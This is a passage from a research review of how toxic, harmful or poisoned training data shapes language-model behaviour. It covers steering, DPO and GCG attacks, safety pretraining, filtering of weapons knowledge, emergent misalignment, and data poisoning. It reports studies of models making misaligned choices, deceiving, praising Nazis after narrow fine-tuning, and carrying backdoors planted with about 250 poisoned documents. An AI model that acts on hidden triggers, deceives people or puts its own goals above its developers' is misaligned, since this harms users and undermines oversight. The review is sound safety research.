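| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
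| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Li and colleagues also tried two methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, which label each training text for toxicity and prompt the model for non-toxic text at generation time. The better of the two had toxicity scores of 18.99 on ToxiGen and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The model with 10% toxic text and weak steering had lower toxicity on both tests and a lower loss.

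### Comparing models with equal damage

Each row of the table compares the two models at the same steering strength, but strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 10% model's by 0.61. A fairer comparison is between settings that give the models similar losses, such as strong steering for the clean model (2.88) and medium steering for the 10% model (2.85). In that comparison, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

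With weak steering, the losses are 2.63 and 2.65, and the 10% model does better on both tests. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a rough estimate of its advantage at equal loss.

| Loss of both models | Advantage of 10% toxic text on ToxiGen | Advantage on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| 2.72 | 14.9 | 2.4 |
| 2.85 | 13.2 | 0.4 |

The advantage is large throughout on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts it is modest under light steering and nearly gone at a loss of 2.85. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues fitted their probes to ToxiGen statements. If the steering used the same directions, it would work best on similar prompts.

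Steering away from the toxicity direction might also lower the toxicity score partly by making the model avoid mentioning the groups that abusive posts target, and the tests would count that loss as a success. The words closest to this direction included "Gay" in the clean model and "Jew" and "Jews" in the model trained on 4chan, none of which is toxic in itself.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

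Most developers change a model's behaviour by further training rather than by steering. Li and colleagues therefore also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

| Toxic share | ToxiGen, fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, fine-tuning | ToxiGen, DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, DPO |
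|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

With both fine-tuning and DPO, toxicity was lowest with 15% toxic text on ToxiGen and with 10% on RealToxicityPrompts. Adding toxic text reduced toxicity by at most 2.2 points with fine-tuning, but by much more with DPO. With DPO and 10% toxic text, toxicity was 29% lower than with clean text on ToxiGen and 56% lower on RealToxicityPrompts, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73.

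The DPO results are more persuasive than the steering results. They involve no probes, and the larger gain is on the test where the advantage from steering was weak. A quirk of ToxiGen would not easily explain both patterns.

The evidence that some toxic text helped DPO is much better than the evidence that 10% is the best amount. The scores at 10% and 15% differ by less than 0.6 points in all four columns. The agreement between the columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every treatment starts from the same pretrained models, and there are only two at each level. If the two models at 10% were unusually easy to detoxify, every curve would dip there. Li and colleagues say that practitioners should determine the best amount by experiment.

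### Resistance to attack

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful content. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

The last two figures correspond to 92 and 77 successes. If the two sets of 200 results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

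√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

The difference of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +17 points. If both models were tested on the same 200 requests, comparing them request by request could be more sensitive.

Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because strong steering damaged the other model considerably more than the clean one (a loss of 3.23 versus 2.88). A model that writes worse text in general may also be worse at writing harmful instructions.

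### More tokens, or more toxic tokens?

Because Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a constant amount of C4, the models with more toxic text also trained for longer. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that the ability to steer a model develops during pretraining, at different times for different concepts, so the extra training could itself have an effect. At the 10% level, the extra training is only about a tenth of the total, which seems too little to halve a toxicity score. A more serious problem is that no model was trained with extra posts from a harmless forum, since forum posts of any kind would add informal conversation, which is scarcer in C4.

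Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, made a similar comparison. They took a nearly finished model of the same type and size and replaced about 5% of its last four billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. For comparison, they trained other models on only the harmless sentences from such documents. They ran each version three times and used probes to test how well the models' activations distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones.

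The full documents improved detection but the harmless sentences did not, which suggests that the toxic content matters, and not just the forum style. This confirms the first half of Li and colleagues' argument, that toxic text improves a model's internal concept of toxicity. Wang and colleagues did not test the second half, that a better concept makes toxicity easier to remove.

They also varied the number of toxic tokens from 20 million to 320 million in shorter runs of a billion tokens, with one seed per level. As the number rose, detection kept improving and the generated text became more toxic. Detection alone showed no sign of an optimum within this range.

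### Would 10% suit a larger model?

The degree of superposition depends on the number of concepts relative to the number of dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions, so even a rare concept may get a fairly distinct direction, which could reduce the benefit of adding toxic text.

It also matters whether the concept depends on the share of toxic text or on the amount. The 10% model was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan, which would be only 0.02% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. If about 4% of such a corpus is toxic, as in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, it already contains about 400 billion toxic tokens. If the concept depends on the amount, a large model trained on lightly filtered web text may need no added toxic text.

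An experiment on safety-related text suggests that the text's share of the training data can matter too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that 500 million tokens of such text at the end of pretraining protected a model's later refusals by 9.1 points when they followed 49 billion other tokens, but by only about 0.5 points when they followed four trillion. Converting the 10% figure into one for a large model would require similar experiments on toxic text at several scales.

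The experiment also uses 4chan to represent toxic text in general, which limits the result. 4chan has its own slang, format and favourite targets. Those targets overlap heavily with the groups attacked in ToxiGen's toxic statements, which are mostly ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. A model might represent workplace bullying or threats between former partners quite differently. Not every 4chan post is abusive, either, so adding 10% 4chan data means adding less than 10% toxic text.

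### Learning to recognise toxic text without writing it

The main purpose of the experiment by Wang and colleagues was to separate two effects of toxic text. When a model trains on an abusive comment in the ordinary way, it learns to predict the abusive words, and so to write them. It also learns how other people's harmless words follow from the abuse. Wang and colleagues kept the toxic tokens in the text but left them out of the loss:

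loss = − (sum over harmless tokens of log p(token | all earlier tokens, including toxic ones))

Models trained in this way detected toxicity better than models trained on the same documents with the ordinary loss, and they generated much less toxic text. Their advantage remained after instruction tuning. This resembles the result for corrected mistakes in mathematics, where models kept the whole benefit when the mistaken words did not count towards the loss. In both cases, the benefit seems to come from the text that follows the toxic passage or the mistake.

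The finding weakens the case that ordinary training has an optimal fraction of toxic text. A developer who wants a model that detects toxicity well can train on plenty of toxic text and avoid most of the trade-off by turning off the loss on the toxic tokens. Whether such a model would also respond better to steering or DPO remains to be tested.

The benefit of keeping unwanted text may also be specific to toxic text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. When they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as one trained on unfiltered text, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. A model pretrained with whole documents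 removed had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones.

They suggest that the first model only had to detect unfamiliar words. That wouldn't work for toxic text, because abuse consists largely of ordinary words in abusive combinations, and a model has to be trained on those combinations to recognise them.

### Cleaning the text instead

Other researchers try to remove the toxicity while keeping whatever else the text contains. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that post-training and steering can only suppress what a model has already learned, so it is better to clean the data. Their method rewrites each toxic text in three steps:

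1. A language model receives the text with an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity and with the same meaning.
2. A smaller model, fine-tuned on toxic text, predicts each next word alongside it. Where the toxic model favours a word much more than the rewriting model does, the method lowers that word's score. The more the two models disagree, the more words it affects and the harder it pushes.
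3. The method produces several versions and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

They applied this to a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned existing models on the result. They mainly measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. For GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, this chance fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of toxicity covered by the rewriting and from 40% to 19% on other kinds. The best competing method lowered it to 42% and 25%, respectively. For LLaMA2-7B, it fell from 59% to 16% on the covered kinds.

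However, the models' writing became duller and less natural. The share of distinct three-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a standard language model, rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one point for GPT2-XL and by 2.3 points for LLaMA2-7B.

These models had already been pretrained on uncleaned text, so the experiment tests fine-tuning on rewritten hate speech. It shows that this fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less toxic, but not that pretraining on rewritten text would produce a better model than pretraining on the original.

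Rewriting seems feasible for very toxic sources. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes rewriting 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan dataset that Li and colleagues used. The rewritten messages had lower toxicity scores than conversations the rewriting model generated from scratch. A third option, described in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), is to leave the text unchanged but suppress, during training, the influence of the tokens estimated to contribute most to toxic output. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models.

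The choice between removing toxic text and adding it also depends on who will control the finished model. Before any treatment, the model trained with 10% toxic text scored 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model trained on clean data scored 31.15. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the steering on. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can turn the steering off and get a more toxic model than if the company had never added the 4chan posts.

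## Filtering, rewriting or adding text about harm

In the toxic-text experiment, adding about 10% unedited 4chan posts gave the best results. Developers can also rewrite harmful text, mark it with a warning or pair it with a refusal. These changes to how the training data presents harm seem to affect a model's behavior more than the amount of harmful text does.

The amount of harmful text is also hard to measure. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier flagged 4.7% of documents as harmful. But an audit of 975 documents that it had rated severe confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and found 61% harmless, including source code and chemical safety data sheets. A dataset reported as 5% harmful may therefore contain much less harmful text than that.

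### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They used language models to turn the harmful documents into three kinds of new text:

- Rewritten text keeps the facts of documents with scores of 1 to 3 and adds context. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
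- Refusals come from documents with scores of 4 and 5. Each is a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why.
- Moral education turns those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is harmful.

Every model then had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. All the models then refused nearly everything they should, so Maini and colleagues compared them after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals, and it nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

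| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful documents made the model slightly less safe, while adding each kind of new text made it safer. In Maini and colleagues' figures, refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although they describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. Moral education was added last, when there was less left to gain.

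The experiment doesn't show how much of each ingredient is best, because it only adds them one after another. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of how harm is presented from the effect of where the new text came from. Llama 3.1 8B, which already refuses harmful requests, generated much of that text, so the new models may have picked up some of its behavior. A useful control would be to train on the same amount of Llama-generated text about harmless subjects.

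The 5-point rise from filtering is the least certain of these results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Together, the two studies suggest that deleting harmful text does little to improve refusals, but they are weaker evidence that it does damage.

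### Warning tags

Maini and colleagues also inserted a special warning token at random positions in harmful training passages and never in harmless ones. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations. At each step, it discards the half for which the model gives the warning token the highest probability of coming next, then continues with the most likely of the rest.

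Inserting warning tags at 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than inserting them at 3% or 10%. The paper doesn't give the three rates, so the difference could be tiny. These percentages describe how densely the tags appear within harmful text, not what share of the corpus is harmful.

A simple calculation suggests why the density might have an interior optimum. If tags fill a share r of the positions in harmful text, a well-calibrated model predicts

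P(next token is a tag) = r × P(the passage is harmful, given the text so far)

The value of r doesn't change which candidate looks most harmful, so its effect must come through training. More tags give the model more practice at predicting them, but they also break up the text. The search also steers away from tags, so the model's own output contains none. A harmful passage of 100 tokens would have no tags by chance about 4.8% of the time at a tag density of 3%, 0.6% at 5% and 0.003% at 10%. With dense tags, their absence is strong evidence that a passage is harmless, so the model might give the tag a low probability even halfway through a harmful answer.

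After maths fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. However, the second model had ordinary pretraining. If the first model's pretraining also included the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, the fair comparison is between a fall from 20.0% to 8% and one from 38.8% to 30%. Tags in pretraining would still lower the rate more, but the advantage would be much smaller than the gap between 8% and 30%.

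### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also used rewritten text, refusals and tags, but varied when they introduced them. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens, at first only on harmless text. The additions began at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary text generation, the base models that first received safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model that never received it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at about 20% worked best. With the tag-based search, starting from the beginning of training worked best, probably because the model then had the longest time to learn what the tags mean. But against attacks with GCG, the automated prompt search, the tag-based search best protected the models that started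 at 20% and 60%.

A later start also means less safety data. The four models trained on the safety mixture for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters beyond the amount, because more safety data did not consistently give a safer model. That doesn't follow, because the same pattern would appear if safety rose and then fell as the amount increased. Separating the two effects would require giving each model the same amount of safety data at different times.

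Safety data did not obviously reduce general ability. The model trained with safety data from the start averaged 37.2% accuracy on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for the model trained on harmless text alone. On trivia questions, they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. Deleting harmful documents may remove ordinary facts that rewriting can keep, although the model trained with safety data might also have gained from the quality of the synthetic text.

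### Text about how AI systems behave

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A language model that is told it is an AI assistant might behave like the systems in that writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality data.

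One model was trained on web documents filtered with a list of keywords to remove text about AI, which cut about 9% of the documents. Other models were trained with added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the tokens. These included news reports, research papers and scenes from science fiction, each describing an AI that faces a difficult choice. In one set the AI behaves badly, and in the other it considers the bad option and rejects it.

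The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not in the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, meaning choices that go against what the developers intend.

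| Training data | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour added in a final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
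| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour added in a final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Documents about good behaviour had by far the clearest benefit, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Filtering helped less. Combining the two added little, since after post-training the rate was 15.6% with both and 13.2% with the documents alone.

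With two options, a model that answers at random makes the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The ordinary model made it 45% of the time, and the model trained with bad behaviour added throughout made it 51% of the time. Both rates are close to chance, and the ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, so these rates are poor evidence that either model had learned to misbehave. The rates of 67% and 74% after late insertion are much better evidence.

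The late insertions used only 500 million tokens of synthetic text, but they changed the base models more than spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout training did. The synthetic documents made up half of the last billion training tokens. The overall share of such text in training therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect, at least before post-training.

Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary model after post-training, at 26.9% compared with 34.9% (lower is better). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later, as Li and colleagues argued for toxicity. If so, timing must matter a great deal, because late exposure to the same kind of document left the model worse than the ordinary one. Even 26.9% is twice the figure for the model trained on text about good behaviour.

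Chance could also be responsible. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and each full run cost about $35,000. Their error bars cover eight ways of presenting the questions rather than different seeds. They also could not explain why the misaligned choices of the model in question fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad-behaviour documents had not changed.

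They also tested only one amount of documents when adding them throughout training, so the results don't show how the effect changes with the amount. And choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, where nobody lists the options.

The content of the documents seems to matter more than their number. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. The novels worked much less well than the 500 million tokens of documents about specific dilemmas. The dilemmas had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions, but another difference is that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery.

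The documents about good behaviour lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and they did not protect against the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can cause.

### The amount and form of the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of such documents from a million to a billion tokens, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their main setting, the model assigns ships to fictional trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. One model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

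They then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before. Across the range tested, the mix of fine-tuning examples had more influence than the number of documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of two rules in the documents with an equal amount of description, the model was less likely to follow those rules.

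Training on documents about misbehaviour can also help if the misbehaviour is confined to a special context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of documents describing how AI systems may misbehave in a context marked by an invented "quarantine" token but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice inside that context and tested it outside. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents, and wider misalignment was 17% rather than 41%. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method reduced risky advice further and wider misalignment about as much. It adds an instruction to give harmful advice during fine-tuning and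 removes the instruction afterwards.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers who worry about biological weapons want a model that can't explain how to make a pathogen, even if someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to achieve this in 6.9-billion-parameter models by filtering their pretraining data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical word list, about 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in midtraining. A looser version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier and removed only 5.0% of the midtraining documents. The researchers replaced what they removed with other text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

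The tests used questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless. When models had to complete an answer without a list of options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general ability. They also held up well when an attacker fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

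Even after filtering, the models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic, prevented this. But no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar study at the AI company Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

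(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Accuracy on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about models with a lot of it.

Chen and colleagues controlled how much text they removed by changing the score at which their classifier rejected a document. The main drawback of strict filtering was that the model knew less about ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still filter badly. The classifier that did best on artificial examples made the filter worse when they added it as a second check, and the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered text.

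Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. Stricter filtering made the models worse at predicting medical text, as intended, but also worse at predicting biology text. When both methods had the same effect on medicine, removing individual tokens did less damage to biology than removing whole documents.

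The effect grew with scale. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in that rate made filtering much less effective. In a large enough model, a stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

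How long the ignorance lasts depends on how one measures it. *DETER* (2026) also studied medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters. A filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Training that suppressed medical knowledge raised the number to 2.09 million. Both are far below the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. But predicting the next word of a paper depends partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly without learning the answers to exam questions.

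### Why conduct and knowledge differ

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering is effective at removing knowledge because precise facts come from a small set of documents. A model's conduct does not come from such a small set. A model that can answer harmless questions already has most of what it needs to comply with a harmful one, and deleting harmful text leaves that ability in place. But the deletion may make the model less able to recognise the request as harmful, which it needs to do in order to refuse.

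Removing only some of the harmful text can also work better against harmful knowledge than against harmful behavior. If a procedure requires ten independent facts, and filtering lowers the chance that a model knows each one from 90% to 50%, the chance that it knows all ten falls from 35% to 0.1%. Insults and reckless advice don't require a model to combine many facts, so halving the number of bad examples doesn't reduce them as sharply.

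*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe pictures when filtering had nominally removed all unsafe images from their training data. Filter errors could not account for all of these pictures, and the paper attributes the rest largely to the models' ability to combine elements of safe images. Filtering barely reduced picture quality, so there was no sign that keeping some unsafe images was useful. Later fine-tuning eroded the safety benefit of filtering.

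The best amount of text containing dangerous knowledge is therefore as close to zero as filtering can get without removing too much neighbouring science. If the number of dangerous documents that remain matters more than their share of the corpus, a larger corpus needs a stricter filter. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous knowledge from very few documents.

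None of these experiments gives a reason to remove all harmful text to improve a model's conduct, and most of the gains in conduct came from adding text that shows how to respond to harm. A developer may well want a model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen and also declines to help make one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions, but it was hard to tell neurology from infectious disease using their activations. Such a model could probably learn to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse those about one branch of medicine while answering those about another. This is an argument for a narrow filter, which might remove laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens but keep news reports, history and policy debates about biological weapons.

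## Harmful examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets often contain only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred harmful ones can make up a large share. They can also change how a model behaves far outside the subject they cover. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

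### Why narrow training spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, so wrong rewards can also cause harmful behavior outside the subject of the training.

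To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was active mainly on speech by morally dubious characters, and its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Steering GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misbehaviour.

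Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including nasty ones. A nasty character would give bad advice, so making that character more prominent is an easy way to lower the loss on bad advice, and the character's other habits come with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the finding that pretraining on text about badly behaved AI can affect a model's choices.

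### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, mixing bad examples with correct ones from the same subject in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75% insecure examples, and even then the misalignment was mild. Bad examples changed the model even below these apparent thresholds. At 5% bad data, the toxic-persona feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

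Dubiński and colleagues showed how much the apparent threshold depends on the questions. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs.

| Insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
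|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, the models looked safe even with 90% insecure code. When the questions used the code format, GPT-4o reached nearly its full misalignment at 20% insecure code and showed some at only 5%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it depends on a cue from the training data. They saw it again with a training set of recipes in which the dangerous 20% were all for fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

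With the code format, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but some questions did not follow this pattern. On a question about what the model would wish for, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. With six training runs at each of the key shares, the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. This is no reason to add insecure code, because GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format before fine-tuning.

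Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller amounts in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed wrong medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset and measured how often two open models gave an answer that contradicted their own reasoning. They report bad data as a percentage of the good data, so 50% in the table corresponds to a corruption fraction of a third.

| Bad data relative to good | Llama 3.1 8B, deceptive answers | Qwen2.5 7B, deceptive answers |
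|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | – | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | – |
| 50% | 26.7% | – |

Qwen got worse quickly and then levelled off. Llama seems to have become more honest with 5% bad data, which is the closest thing to a beneficial fraction in any of these experiments. But judging from the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so the improvement is only eight questions, or about one standard error. Llama's other scores vary by similar amounts.

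A second test measured whether the models stuck to what they believed when pressured to lie. Fine-tuning on 1% bad data lowered Qwen's honesty score by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found a similar pattern at the other end of the range, where reducing the share of bad data from 50% improved honesty only marginally. If the first few per cent of bad data cause most of the damage, cutting the share from 50% to 20% achieves little, and removing the last few per cent matters most.

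Training on good data afterwards can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well. But both results came from tests with plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful conversations, and it still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the code format as without it, although the rate with the format was only 0.41%.

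### Which examples, and how many

Some bad examples affect a model more than others, and a corruption fraction doesn't capture these differences. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a developer can't reuse one list of the worst examples across models.

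For some kinds of harm, the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents in training sets of different sizes, and every model developed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The behaviour in this case was producing gibberish. The result held across three training runs for each setting, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

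The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's training set and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. If a developer tolerated 0.001% poisoned text, the smaller dataset could include about 71 such documents, fewer than the 100 that failed, while the larger could include about 1,550, six times the 250 needed.

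When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples needed also hardly changed as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Clean data probably does little to counteract a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger. Emergent misalignment on plain questions is different because the good and bad examples push the same answers in opposite directions.

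Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, so 250 documents may not be enough to affect a finished assistant.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues measured how often a model answered in German when a prompt contained a certain name. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name was present, and still never when it was absent. Training on the poisoned examples alone for equally long also gave 0%, so the extra training steps did not cause the increase.

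With the total held at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% when no examples were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. This is an inverted U, but its peak is the worst outcome for a developer.

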